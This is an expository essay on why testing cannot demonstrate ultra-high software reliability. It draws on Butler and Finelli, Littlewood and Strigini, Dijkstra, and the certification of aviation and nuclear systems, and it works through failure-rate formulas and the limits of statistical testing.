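# Why testing cannot demonstrate ultra-high reliability: lessons from safety-critical software

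## Faults, failures and the one-in-a-billion target

Safety-critical software is software whose failure can kill people or cause comparable harm. It moves the control surfaces of airliners, triggers the emergency shutdown of nuclear reactors and runs radiation therapy machines. The people who commission or license such systems often set a maximum failure rate. For a system on which an airliner's survival depends, the usual limit is one failure per billion flight hours, or 10^-9 per hour.

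Butler and Finelli, at NASA's Langley Research Center, argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that a program cannot practically be run for long enough to check a limit like that by counting its failures. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) came to much the same conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* by examining each kind of evidence an engineer might offer, from test results to mathematical proof. The same question now arises for self-driving cars and language models, which people also judge largely by how they perform in tests.

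### Faults and failures

A fault, or bug, is a defect in a program. A failure is an occasion when the program does the wrong thing in use. Suppose the software in a shop's till adds up the bill wrongly whenever a basket holds more than 99 items. The fault is in the code from the day the programmer writes it, but it causes no failure until a customer buys more than 99 items, which may never happen.

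The number of faults in a program is a poor guide to how often it fails. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, reproduces figures that an earlier researcher, Adams, compiled from problem reports on large IBM systems. About a third of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running.

Aviation regulators make the same distinction in slightly different words. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), defines an "error" as a mistake in requirements, design or implementation, and a failure as an occurrence after which a component no longer functions as intended. Errors can cause failures, but the FAA does not count them as failures.

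Software failures also differ in origin from the failures of a worn part. A pump that starts to leak has changed physically, perhaps because a seal has worn through, but a program does not wear out. Butler and Finelli point out that a program's faults are present from the start and remain throughout its life unless somebody removes them. Littlewood (1996), in *Evaluation of Software Dependability*, calls software "pure design", meaning that every software failure results from a human intellectual mistake.

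A mechanical engineer can load a bracket with far more weight than it will ever carry and infer that it will hold under the normal load. This works because brackets behave continuously, so a little less weight means a little less strain. Littlewood and Strigini note that software lacks this continuity and usually has no identifiable stress to increase. A till can work perfectly with 99 items and fail at 100, and successful tests with smaller baskets would not reveal the fault.

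Like software, complicated hardware has design faults. Littlewood and Strigini therefore reject the suggestion, which they say they sometimes hear, that a critical function should be built without software. If the function is complicated, a pure hardware version may be just as hard to check.

### Why a deterministic program has a failure rate

One reasonable objection to talking about software reliability is that a program does the same thing every time it receives the same input in the same internal state, so chance seems to play no part. Butler and Finelli agree that a program considered on its own is either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification, and that to that extent its "reliability" means nothing. Engineers' vocabulary encourages the objection, since they commonly call the breakdown of a component a "random" failure and a failure due to a design fault a "systematic"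 one.

Littlewood thinks these labels are misleading. The step from fault to failure is systematic, because the program will fail again if the exact circumstances recur, but nobody can say when they will. As he explains in the 1996 essay, people don't know which inputs make the program fail or which inputs it will receive, which in the till's case depend on its customers.

Butler and Finelli turn this into a small mathematical model. A control program typically runs in a cycle, reading its sensors and producing an output perhaps 10 to 100 times a second. Let p be the probability that any one input leads to a failure, and let K be the number of inputs that arrive in an hour. The chance that a single input causes no trouble is 1 − p, and the chance that n inputs in a row cause none is (1 − p)^n. Over t hours the program receives Kt inputs, so the probability of at least one failure is

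P(t) = 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ 1 − e^(−Kpt).

The approximation is very close when p is tiny and there are many inputs. Kp is the failure rate, the expected number of failures per hour of operation. The formula on the right is also the standard one for physical components that break down at a constant rate, so a program's failure rate can be given in the same units as a pump's, even though a program has no physical parts to break.

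Their worked example shows how severe the target is. Take a flight-control program that receives 10 inputs a second, and require that its chance of failing during a 10-hour flight be 10^-9. The flight contains 360,000 inputs. Dividing, p must be no more than 2.78 × 10^-15, which is about one failure in 360 trillion inputs. (This requirement is ten times stricter than 10^-9 per hour, because the same small chance has to cover ten hours. People quote the two loosely as if they were one.)

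The model makes assumptions that are not quite true. It holds p constant, and Butler and Finelli say that if p varied during a flight, estimating it would only get harder. It also treats inputs as independent, but two sensor readings a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical, and one corrupted value in memory can spoil a run of later outputs. Real failures may therefore come in bursts. The effect on the model is limited, because the probability of at least one failure cannot exceed the expected number of failures, Kpt, however the inputs depend on one another.

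More importantly, p depends on both the program and its surroundings. The inputs that a system will meet in real use, and how often each occurs, make up its operational profile. In a corner shop that serves 500 baskets a day, of which one in 100,000 has more than 99 items, the faulty till fails about once in 200 days. In a wholesaler's with the same number of baskets, one in fifty of them that large, the same code fails ten times a day. Littlewood remarks that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and in 2000 he knew of no way to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another. Testing can therefore only yield a failure rate for real use if the testers choose inputs in the same proportions as in real use.

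A failure rate per hour suits a system that runs continuously, but it is a poor measure for a smoke alarm, which sits idle for years and matters to its owner only if it sounds when there is smoke. For that kind of system, engineers use the probability of failure on demand, the chance that the system fails when it is needed. The software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England had a required probability of failure on demand of 10^-3, or one failure in a thousand demands.

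Failure probabilities per demand and failure rates per hour are easy to confuse. Suppose, for illustration, that a reactor needed an emergency shutdown once a year. A failure probability of 10^-3 per demand would then amount to one failed shutdown in a thousand years, or roughly 10^-7 failures per hour. That rate sounds close to the aircraft figure, but the per-demand claim is far easier to check because a tester can simulate one demand after another without waiting out the time between them.

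Choosing the right measure takes judgement. Littlewood and Strigini observe that the danger in flight control is greatest at take-off and landing, which is a reason to state the limit per flight instead of per hour. The American air traffic control system of their day was allowed no more than about 3 seconds out of service per year in total. Littlewood and Strigini would also want to know how those seconds were distributed, because frequent short outages are probably more dangerous than a rare long one.

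### A rate and the confidence in it

The claim that a program fails less than once in a billion hours is about how the program behaves in its operating environment. Stating it with 95% confidence adds a claim about how well the evidence supports it. Similarly, polls of 100 and 10,000 people may both put a candidate at 52%, but only the larger poll gives much reason to believe that figure.

A program's failure rate does not determine how confident anyone can be about it. A careful programmer may write a program with no faults, so its failure rate is zero, but nobody has grounds for confidence in that until someone has checked or run the program. A payroll program that has crashed every month for ten years has a high failure rate, and its users are very confident of that. More testing can raise or lower confidence, but it does not change the failure rate.

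Statisticians disagree about what the 95% refers to. On the classical reading, it means that a program that missed the limit, even narrowly, would have passed the test at most 5% of the time. Littlewood and Strigini prefer the Bayesian reading, in which it is the probability that the claim is true, but they expect the two approaches to agree within a factor of about ten unless someone starts with very strong beliefs.

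On the Bayesian reading, the 5% of doubt that remains at "95% confidence" can account for most of the chance of failure, though the phrase tends to hide this. Suppose the evidence makes it 95% probable that a program's failure rate is 10^-9 per hour and 5% probable that it is 10^-5. The chance of a failure in the next hour is then 0.95 × 10^-9 + 0.05 × 10^-5, or about 5 × 10^-7. That is five hundred times the target, and nearly all of it comes from the 5%. A 10^-9 requirement must therefore include a confidence level, and both figures affect how long a test must last.

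### Where 10^-9 per hour comes from

The one-in-a-billion figure comes from guidance on how to comply with the rule for large aircraft, not from the rule itself. The European rule, like its American counterpart, requires that any catastrophic failure condition be "extremely improbable" and that no single failure be able to cause one. A failure condition is a state, caused by one or more failures or errors, that affects the aircraft or the people in it. It is catastrophic if it would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The FAA calls a condition "extremely improbable" if it is not expected to occur during the whole working life of all aircraft of the type.

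The FAA traces the one-in-a-billion target to the British Civil Aviation Authority and the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. The authority took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours, or 10^-6, and estimated that about 10% of them arose from the design of the aircraft's systems rather than from causes such as weather or crew error. A new aircraft ought to do no worse, so the combined rate of all its catastrophic system failures should be no higher than 10^-7 per flight hour.

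For Concorde, the authority set only this total limit, with no figure for individual catastrophic conditions. A limit on the total is awkward to work with because nobody can tell whether a design meets it until someone has analysed every system on the aircraft numerically and added up the results. In its general requirements, the authority therefore assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the 10^-7 total, which is 10^-9. The FAA adopted the figure in 1982. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives the same derivation in *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, part of its rules and guidance, and admits there that the hundred was "assumed, arbitrarily".

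If a modern aircraft had a thousand such conditions, each at its limit of 10^-9, they would add up to 10^-6, the entire accident rate from which the British authority began. The FAA denies that 10^-9 is a goal or expectation for accident rates, and it does not accept a calculated 10^-9 as sufficient if experience indicates that the failure can occur. It keeps the value because it considers the service record acceptable for aircraft whose makers used the figure alongside engineering judgement and designs that tolerate any single failure.

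Littlewood and Strigini note in parentheses that the aircraft requirement excludes software faults. Regulators approve software by a different route, which sets no failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini think this exemption is unreasonable. They argue that if everything else in a risk calculation has a number, the software should have one too, along with a convincing demonstration that the software meets it.

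The 10^-9 limit is less extreme than it looks, because it applies to every aircraft of a type and fleets accumulate hours quickly. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, but Littlewood and Strigini consider 1,000 aircraft in service for 30 years and find a probability of about 0.1 of at least one such failure. Their figure follows if each aircraft flies a little over nine hours a day, since the fleet then flies 10^8 hours in that time, and 10^8 × 10^-9 is 0.1. They do not find the limit excessive, since the system is likely to be one of many critical systems on board. If the limit were 10^-7, the same fleet should expect ten catastrophes from that one system.

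Butler and Finelli sort failure rates into three bands. The times in the table are the reciprocals of the rates.

| Band | Failures per hour | Average running time per failure |
|---|---|---|
| Low reliability | more than 10^-3 | less than six weeks |
| Moderate reliability | 10^-3 to 10^-7 | six weeks to about 1,100 years |
| Ultra-high reliability | less than 10^-7 | more than about 1,100 years |

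The FAA allows "major" failure conditions, which significantly reduce safety margins, to occur at a rate of up to about 10^-5 per hour, which is moderate reliability. The limit for "hazardous" conditions, which may kill or seriously injure a few people, is about 10^-7, where the ultra-high band begins. The limit for catastrophic conditions is a hundred times lower, at about 10^-9. Some requirements are stricter still. Littlewood and Strigini mention a processor for urban trains with a permitted failure rate of 10^-12 per hour, or one failure in about 114 million years of running.

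## Dijkstra's remark that testing cannot show the absence of bugs

More than twenty years before Butler and Finelli published their calculation, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra gave a shorter argument that testing cannot show the absence of bugs. People still quote his conclusion when somebody relies on tests. It concerns whether bugs exist, which is a different question from whether testing can establish a very low failure rate.

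### Where the remark comes from

In October 1969 the NATO Science Committee sponsored a conference on software engineering near Rome. According to the history *Dijkstra's Crisis*, participants at the previous year's meeting in Garmisch, Germany, had agreed that a "software crisis" was raging. Projects ran late and over budget, and often produced nothing useful.

Buxton and Randell (1970), in *Software Engineering Techniques*, the report of the Rome conference, give Dijkstra's spoken remark as "Testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs." It is printed straight after a comment by the American computer scientist Alan Perlis, who thought nearly the opposite, that a number of properly studied test cases "will exhaust the testing problem". Buxton and Randell edited the discussion and grouped it by subject, so Dijkstra may not have been answering Perlis directly.

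Dijkstra (1970) had already written a longer version in *Notes on Structured Programming*: "Program testing can be used to show the presence of bugs ..." The notes date from August 1969, and he presents the sentence as a corollary of the argument before it. The same sentence appears in *Structured programming*, his working paper for the Rome conference.

The remark has since been misquoted. In 1995 a mailing list member asked for the source of a version in which testing is "useless" for showing the absence of errors, and Paulson (1995) replied with Dijkstra's exact sentence. The misquotation makes a stronger claim, because tests that cannot prove a program free of bugs may still be good evidence that it seldom fails.

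### The multiplier

Dijkstra's example was a computer at his university with a circuit for multiplying two whole numbers, each written with 27 binary digits. He asked how anyone could be sure that the circuit was correct. Testing every multiplication would be a finite task, but it would cover 2^54 pairs, or about 18 million billion, because each number can take 2^27 values.

A single multiplication took some tens of microseconds, and Dijkstra estimated that performing every possible multiplication would take more than 10,000 years. In a lecture, *On the reliability of programs*, he assumed a speed of 2^14 multiplications a second, which gives a total of 2^40 seconds. He rounded this to 30,000 years.

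The machine would therefore perform only a negligible fraction of the possible multiplications in its lifetime. Dijkstra gave two reasons why the circuit must still get all of them right. First, nobody knows in advance which multiplications the machine will have to do. Second, a programmer who writes "price times quantity" is reasoning about products in general, not particular numbers, which is safe only if every product is correct.

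Dijkstra supposes that the tester treats the circuit as a black box, looking only at its inputs and outputs. A correct answer for one pair of numbers then guarantees nothing about any other pair, just as a till that handles 99 items correctly may fail at 100. The tests may miss whole classes of critical multiplications. One wrong answer is therefore enough to prove that there is a bug, but the tester cannot prove that there is none with any feasible number of right answers.

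The problem gets worse as programs grow. If a program has N components and each is correct with probability p, Dijkstra puts the chance that the whole program is correct at roughly p^N. With 1,000 components, each 99% likely to be correct, that chance is about 1 in 23,000, so a level of confidence that seems high enough for a single component is far too low for the components of a large program.

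Some participants at Rome wanted software that would generate test cases automatically. Dijkstra, in *The Programming Task Considered as an Intellectual Challenge*, doubted that this would help. He wanted programmers to stop treating programs as black boxes and to write them so that a person could show that they were correct by reasoning about their text.

In the Rome paper he shows how much the way a program is written can affect the work of reasoning about it. A program that makes 20 either/or choices in a row has 2^20 routes through it, about a million, and following each route separately takes about 21 million steps of reasoning. The programmer can instead describe each choice by a result that holds whichever branch the program takes, so that "if x is negative, change its sign" becomes "replace x by its absolute value". The reasoning then takes 60 steps, by Dijkstra's count.

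Dijkstra saw no reason why this approach should not eventually reduce the number of test cases to zero. But he had tried it only on fairly small programs and said he had no experimental evidence for large ones. Proof also has weaknesses.

### When a finite set of tests is enough

Dijkstra's "never" is too strong if taken literally, because exhaustive testing, which tries every possible input, can show the absence of bugs. Bertolino and Strigini, in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, limit their version of the claim to "non-exhaustive" testing. For some programs, exhaustive testing is easy. The newsletter essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* gives the example of a function that has to work for any date within 10,000 years of today. That is about 7.3 million dates, which a computer checking a million a second can test in about seven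 seconds.

The tester also needs a test oracle, a way to determine whether each answer is right. For dates, it might be a second program, written separately. If the oracle is wrong, passing every test shows only that the function gives the same answers as the oracle. A date outside the range might still crash the computer, which would be a bug even if no ordinary user ever entered such a date.

Dijkstra's argument still holds, although modern hardware could test every input to his multiplier. At a billion multiplications a second, one machine would test all 2^54 pairs in about seven months, and a thousand machines working in parallel would take five hours. But many computers now multiply 64-bit integers, which have 2^128 possible pairs, and the same thousand machines would need about 10^19 years to test them all.

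A few tests can also prove a program correct for infinitely many inputs if the tester already knows enough about the program. Suppose a shop's program calculates delivery charges, and the tester knows that it does exact arithmetic and always charges a fixed fee plus a rate per kilogram. Correct charges for two different weights then prove the program right for every weight, because two different straight lines cross at most once. But the tester can't learn from the two results that the program has this form, since some line of code might change the rate above 30 kilograms. The tester has to read the code to rule that out.

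Perlis probably thought the difficulty lay in choosing the right test cases, and that a proof of the algorithm would follow once they were chosen. But a tester can only know which cases are right by reasoning about the program. Dijkstra accepted that kind of testing. In his lecture he describes studying a mechanism's internal structure until one is convinced that if certain cases work, all the others must work too. At Rome, the British computer scientist Tony Hoare similarly proposed using tests to establish the starting points of a proof by induction.

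Exhaustive testing also requires some knowledge of the multiplier's internal design. If a fault let one multiplication affect the next, trying every pair of integers once would not be enough. The tester would have to try every pair after every possible previous pair, and those 2^108 cases would take the thousand fast machines about ten trillion years. A tester who declares the multiplier correct after 2^54 tests is assuming that earlier multiplications do not affect later ones, and must base that assumption on the design.

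Many programs keep information from earlier inputs. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, suggest treating the sequence of inputs since the program was last reset as a single input. They admit that this is somewhat artificial, but it shows how quickly the number of possible inputs grows. A controller that reads one on/off sensor ten times a second takes 600 readings in a minute, and there are 2^600 possible sequences of them, a number with 181 digits. If the exact timing of the readings also matters, there are even more.

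### Whether bugs exist and how often they matter

Later in the same discussion at Rome, a participant named Lucas described a mistake in a compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine instructions. The compiler's developers and product testing had both missed the mistake, but an attempt to prove the mechanism correct revealed it. Another participant asked how often such obscure errors turn up. Lucas answered, "Nobody knows how often these cases turn up," and he thought the proof worthwhile even if only one user ever met the error.

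Lucas, like Dijkstra, wanted to know whether the program had a bug, while the questioner wanted to know how often the bug would cause a failure, which is what reliability engineers try to measure. Dijkstra's claim is a logical one, that passing tests does not prove a program has no bugs unless the tests are exhaustive or the tester knows something about the program's structure. Reliability engineers make the quantitative claim that, for a target such as 10^-9 failures per hour, no feasible amount of testing gives good grounds for believing that failures are rare enough.

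Dijkstra's claim does not imply the engineers' claim. The faulty till has a bug, but the owner of the corner shop may be content with one wrong bill in 100,000. If a few thousand baskets chosen at random were all added up correctly, that would be decent evidence that the till fails on fewer than one basket in a thousand, though it would not prove that the till has no bugs. If the requirement is one in a thousand, Dijkstra's remark is true of the till but is no reason to reject it.

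The engineers' claim does not imply Dijkstra's either, because it covers only tests in which the tester draws inputs at random and counts failures. If the date function is wrong on exactly one of the 7.3 million dates, and all are equally likely in use, it fails about once in 7.3 million uses, more than a hundred times as often as once in a billion. A tester who draws 7.3 million dates at random will repeat some and miss others, and has a 37% chance of missing the bad one, whereas trying each date once is certain to find it.

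Someone who takes Dijkstra to have shown that tests are worthless will reject sound evidence for a modest reliability requirement. The opposite mistake seems more dangerous in safety-critical work. An engineer may agree that no test can prove perfection but still assume that a long series of passes shows failure is rare enough, which is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

### Testing to find bugs and testing to estimate a failure rate

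People test programs to find bugs they can fix and to learn how reliable the programs are. Frankl and colleagues call the first "debug testing" and the second "operational testing". Operational testing is statistical testing, in which the tester draws inputs at random from the operational profile.

A tester looking for bugs picks inputs that seem likely to cause trouble, such as empty or very large baskets, or tries to run every line of code at least once. A tester estimating the failure rate instead has to pick inputs in the proportions in which they occur in real use.

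Results from the bug hunt therefore do not reveal the failure rate in use. Suppose a tester tries the till with 0, 1, 99 and 100 items, and one of the four tests fails, while in the corner shop only one basket in 100,000 does. Such tests can also underestimate the failure rate. If the tester's hunches are wrong, every test may pass even though the till fails on ordinary inputs that the tester thought too dull to try. A tester who knew how common each kind of input was in use could correct for this by weighting the results, but would still need to choose inputs at random within each kind.

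It might seem that finding more bugs must at least leave a more reliable program. Frankl and colleagues show that this need not be so either. They describe a program by its failure regions, a failure region being the set of inputs that a particular fix would cure. (They avoid the word "fault" because two programmers may fix the same failure in different ways and disagree about what the bug was.)

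In one of their examples, a program has six failure regions. In use, 1% of inputs fall in a large region and 0.1% in each of five small ones, so the program fails on 1.5% of inputs. Reaching the target of 1% or less requires fixing either the large region or all five small ones. One tester draws six inputs from the operational profile. The other is good at guessing where the small regions are and tries once to hit each of the six regions, with a 50% chance of hitting each small one and a 1% chance of hitting the large one.

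| Method | Chance of finding a failure | Chance of reaching the target | Average failure probability after fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six bug-finding tests | 97% | 4.1% | 1.24% |
| Six statistical tests | 9% | 5.8% | 1.44% |

The bug-finder almost always has something to fix but is still less likely to meet the target. The program does end up slightly better on average, and if the bug-finder were certain to hit every small region, it would always meet the target. Frankl and colleagues admit that the example is contrived and that its failure rates are far higher than those of critical software. They also assume that testers notice every failure and that every fix works. Their general point still holds, because it requires only that some regions matter much more than others. In what they call the "debugger's nightmare", testers keep finding and fixing failures that almost never occur in use,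 and the program hardly improves.

Bug-finding tests still have a place in testing critical software. If a program already fails extremely rarely, statistical tests will almost never reveal a failure to fix. Frankl and colleagues conclude that bug-finding tests are then the only kind with some hope of improving the program further. But even if they brought the failure rate below 10^-9, they could not demonstrate that they had, because doing so would take an infeasible number of statistical tests.

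## How much failure-free testing a low failure rate requires

Even a statistical test with no failures supports only a limited claim about a program's reliability, because a program that fails now and then can pass by luck. For a limit of 10^-9 failures per hour, the test must run for about three billion hours to make such luck unlikely.

### From a clean record to a claim

Suppose the maker of a smoke alarm wants to show that it fails in no more than one fire in ten. An alarm exactly at that limit has a 0.9 chance of passing any single test and a 0.9^10 chance, or 35%, of passing ten in a row, so ten passes are weak evidence. Its chance of passing 29 in a row is 0.9^29, or 4.7%, and the chance is even lower for an alarm worse than the limit. After 29 straight passes, the maker can claim with 95% confidence, in the classical sense, that the alarm meets the limit.

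The same reasoning works for any limit p on the probability of failure on demand and any confidence C. The number of failure-free demands, n, must be large enough that

(1 − p)^n ≤ 1 − C.

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(1 − C)/ln(1 − p). When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

n ≈ −ln(1 − C)/p.

To show that the probability of failure per demand is no more than p, the tester needs roughly 3/p failure-free demands for 95% confidence and 4.6/p for 99%, since −ln(0.05) is about 3.0 and −ln(0.01) is about 4.6. For the 10^-3 limit set for the Sizewell B shutdown software, the exact numbers are 2,995 and 4,603.

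For a system that runs continuously, the chance of surviving t hours at a failure rate of r per hour is e^(−rt). Setting this equal to 1 − C and solving for t gives

t = −ln(1 − C)/r,

which is about 3/r hours at 95% and 4.6/r at 99%.

| Limit, failures per hour | Failure-free hours for 95% | Failure-free hours for 99% | Time for 95%, one copy | Time for 95%, 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-4 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 3.4 years | 30 hours |
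| 10^-5 | 300,000 | 460,000 | 34 years | 12 days |
| 10^-6 | 3 million | 4.6 million | 340 years | 4 months |
| 10^-7 | 30 million | 46 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 10^-8 | 300 million | 460 million | 34,000 years | 34 years |
| 10^-9 | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

For a limit per demand, the two columns of hours give the number of failure-free demands needed. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, give the same multiples, as does an annex to IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. The annex requires developers to show more, though. For the standard's highest safety level, which covers rates from 10^-9 up to 10^-8 per hour, it lists 3 billion hours. Ladkin and Littlewood list 300 million because they require only that the rate be below the top of that range.

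Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% requires about 50% more testing, while lowering the failure-rate limit by a factor of ten requires ten times as much. The formula does not depend on the program's length or complexity, because the tester looks only at whether it fails.

Software that meets the requirement can still fail the test. A program whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has only a 5% chance of getting through the 95% test without a failure. If its failure rate is a tenth of the limit, the chance is still only 74%, and the rate has to be nearly 60 times lower than the limit for the chance to reach 95%. A company that wants to be fairly sure of passing must therefore build software far more reliable than its customer asked for, or plan a longer test that allows a few failures.

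### When a test produces a failure

A test that allows one failure must run 58% longer than one that allows none. If the true failure rate equals the limit r, the expected number of failures in t hours is rt, and the chance of seeing at most one is e^(−rt)(1 + rt), which falls to 5% when rt is about 4.7. For a limit of 10^-9 per hour, the test takes 4.7 billion hours, or about 540,000 years on one copy. Allowing two failures raises the requirement to 6.3/r hours.

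If the tester sees one failure and does not extend the test, the confidence drops. In a test of length 3/r, the chance of at most one failure is 4e^(−3), or 20%, which leaves 80% confidence. American defence programmes use this as a rule of thumb. STAT T&E COE (2013), a report on reliability testing for military acquisition, describes an imaginary drone that must average 100 hours of flight between failures. Its testers fly it for 300 hours and accept it if it fails no more than once. 80% confidence may be enough for a drone, but it would leave considerable doubt about an airliner's flight controls.

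The tester also has to decide beforehand how many failures to accept. If a tester plans a failure-free test, sees a failure, and only then extends the run to 4.7/r, a bad program gets two chances to pass. A program with a failure rate of exactly r would pass 7.6% of the time, so the true confidence is about 92%, not 95%.

In safety-critical work, programmers would fix any fault that caused a catastrophic failure in a test, and the fixed program is a different program. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, conclude that the count must go back to zero after any failure. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain that a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount. They see no way to become confident that a fix has introduced no new fault except to run the program for a long time without seeing one. A failure in the last week of a three-billion-hour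 test could therefore require another three billion hours of testing. Reliability growth models, which predict the effect of fixes from the times between past failures, are an attempt to improve on restarting the count.

### Butler and Finelli's figures

Butler and Finelli calculate that testing one copy of a program would take 1,141,550 years and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years. These figures differ from those in the table above for two reasons.

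Their target, a failure probability of 10^-9 over a ten-hour mission, amounts to 10^-10 failures per hour, a tenth of the strictest limit in the table. A program that just meets this target runs for an average of 10^10 hours, or 1,141,550 years, before it fails.

They also calculate the expected wait for the first failure, whereas the table gives the failure-free running time needed for a stated confidence. To claim their target with 95% confidence, a tester would need a failure-free run three times as long as that wait, or about 3.4 million years on one copy and 340 years on 10,000 copies.

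Butler and Finelli say that ending the test at the first failure gives the shortest possible test but makes the errors very large. In an appendix, they compare a program that meets the target with one that fails ten times as often, using a test designed to wrongly reject the good program 5% of the time. If the test ends at the first failure, the bad program passes more than half the time.

To cut that risk to about 1%, the tester has to wait for three failures and accept the program only if the total running time by then is more than 8.18 billion hours. A program that meets the target would take 30 billion hours on average to fail three times, which is 342 years with 10,000 copies running at once. Even that number of copies is optimistic, since Butler and Finelli say that budgets for such systems rarely allow more than ten.

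### The premises behind the formula

Ladkin and Littlewood wrote their paper partly because assessors had told them of developers who put an existing product's logged hours into the formula and declare the software good enough. The formula gives a valid answer only if the test inputs match the operational profile, the test oracle is right, the tests are independent of one another, and the software does not change.

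#### The operational profile

If the tests leave out some kind of input, passing them is no evidence about how the program handles it. Suppose one demand in a million is of a kind the tests omit. The program might fail on every such demand, so no number of passes on the others can support a claimed failure rate below 10^-6 per demand. A claim of 10^-9 requires that the omitted kinds make up no more than a billionth of the demands the program receives in use.

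Ladkin and Littlewood give an example of how easily this omission can happen. Some products have a maintenance mode, in which the program stops doing its normal job. A particular combination of inputs switches it on. Records of normal use probably won't include that combination, because nobody regards maintenance as normal use. A customer whose equipment occasionally happens to send it will then see failures that the records gave no reason to expect.

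The relevant inputs also include some that developers do not think of as inputs. In another of Ladkin and Littlewood's cases, developers assured assessors that their software did not rely on satellite navigation signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working as intended.

Ladkin and Littlewood conclude that the inputs in future use must have the same distribution as those in the records, and that a similar distribution is not enough. Discussing an operating system with 100 million failure-free hours, they go further and write that exactly the input sequences in its history must occur again. The formula requires only that future inputs be drawn from the same distribution, just as a pollster can learn about an electorate without assuming that only the people in the sample will vote. Their practical objection still holds, though, since it is hard to see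 how anyone could show that two distributions of such long sequences match.

#### The test oracle

The formula assumes that every failure is detected. If the oracle catches a random half of all failures, a test with no detected failures supports a failure-rate limit twice as high, and doubling the length of the test makes up for this. But an oracle may miss every failure of one kind, for example if the people who wrote it misread the requirements in the same way as the programmers. More testing will not reveal those failures.

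Ladkin and Littlewood therefore require that every failure be detected, even one hidden by another failure, and that there be no false alarms, which would make the program look worse than it is.

#### Independence

Daniels and Tudor, who think most statistical claims about software are unjustified, describe a program that adds one to a counter each time it runs. After the counter reaches 65,535, the next run returns it to zero and gives a wrong answer. A tester who has seen 65,535 correct runs could apply the formula and claim, with 95% confidence, that fewer than one run in 21,000 fails, even though the next run is certain to fail.

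The formula assumes that every run has the same chance of failing, whatever came before. In this program the counter carries information from one run to the next, so the assumption is false. It would be true if the program returned to its starting state after every run, both in the tests and in use. Ladkin and Littlewood say that many reactor protection systems work like this. For a program that keeps information for longer, they treat all the inputs between resets as a single input, as Frankl and colleagues do. One test then lasts as long as one uninterrupted period of use, so for equipment that stays on for a year, each test takes a year.

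The same difficulty affects the thousand-copy column in the table. Daniels and Tudor point out that the formula treats a million copies running for an hour as equal to one copy running for a million hours, although an hour-long run cannot reveal a fault that appears on the second day. Many ten-hour tests are a fair substitute for one long test if the software restarts before each ten-hour flight, but not if it runs for months.

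Copies that run at the same time may also share circumstances. Another of Daniels and Tudor's programs mishandles 29 February. If it had been started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without a failure by the end of 28 February 2020, enough to support a limit of just under 10^-4 per hour. A thousand copies started on the same day would have logged 35 million failure-free hours, apparently enough for a limit below 10^-7 per hour. But they would all have run through the same dates, and all would have failed on 29 February 2020.

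Daniels and Tudor are right that people often overlook dependencies like this one, and that the resulting confidence can be badly exaggerated. But their example is a weaker objection to statistical testing than it looks, because the tester could have sampled the inputs differently. Real use includes every date, so the tests should too. A tester who set the program's clock to random dates would have a 95% chance of hitting 29 February within about 4,400 tests. Some statisticians also try to relax the premise itself, as in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022).

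#### Unchanged software

Failure-free test results apply only to the version of the software that was tested. A one-line change can introduce a fault that makes the program fail on ordinary inputs, and from the outside a tester cannot tell a harmless change from a harmful one. Daniels and Tudor would restart the test after any change unless the developers can justify keeping the old results, and would also limit the claim to the hardware on which the tests ran. A company that updates its software every three months would have to complete each test in that time. To show a failure rate of 10^-9 per hour at 95% confidence, it would need about 1.4 million copies running day and night.

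### Testing faster than real time

The times in the table assume that testing runs in real time. A computer can often process inputs much faster than they arrive in use, and Butler and Finelli calculate how much time this could save.

Suppose a system receives K inputs an hour and each takes R hours to test. For a failure probability of P over a mission of t hours, the probability of failure per input must be about P/(Kt), so the tester should expect to try Kt/P inputs before seeing a failure. That takes RKt/P hours. Butler and Finelli keep R at a tenth of a second and P at 10^-9 for a ten-hour mission, and vary K.

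| Inputs arrive | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 10 a second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 a second | 114,000 years |
| 1 a minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 an hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 a day | 1.32 years |
| 1 a month | 16 days |

The last row is short because a system that receives one input a month processes hardly any in ten hours. It can meet the target even if it fails on one input in about 14 million, and a tester who needs a tenth of a second for each can try that many in 16 days. (As with the earlier figures, these are average waits for a first failure. A failure-free test for 95% confidence would take three times as long, which is still only seven weeks.)

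Butler and Finelli conclude that testers can measure ultra-high reliability for a system that is very slow in use but that they can run very quickly, though they do not think this helps with the systems that worry them. The tester cannot choose K, since a flight-control program has to read its sensors ten or more times a second. Slower systems also usually do more work on each input, so R grows as K falls. Somebody also has to check each answer, which often takes much longer than producing it.

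Pessimism about testing is more justified for flight control than for protection systems, because a tester can simulate the rare demands on a reactor's protection system one after another. If each demand is short, a few weeks of testing can cover decades' worth of them.

### Cheap computing

Computers have become much faster since 1993, but Butler and Finelli were right that checking answers can take up most of the testing time. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) describes tests that Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory ran on a control algorithm already in service. Each processor core ran 320 tests a second, even with simply written software and ordinary hardware. Nearly all of the time went on the oracle, an executable version of the program's formal specification. Without it, a core could run about a million tests a second.

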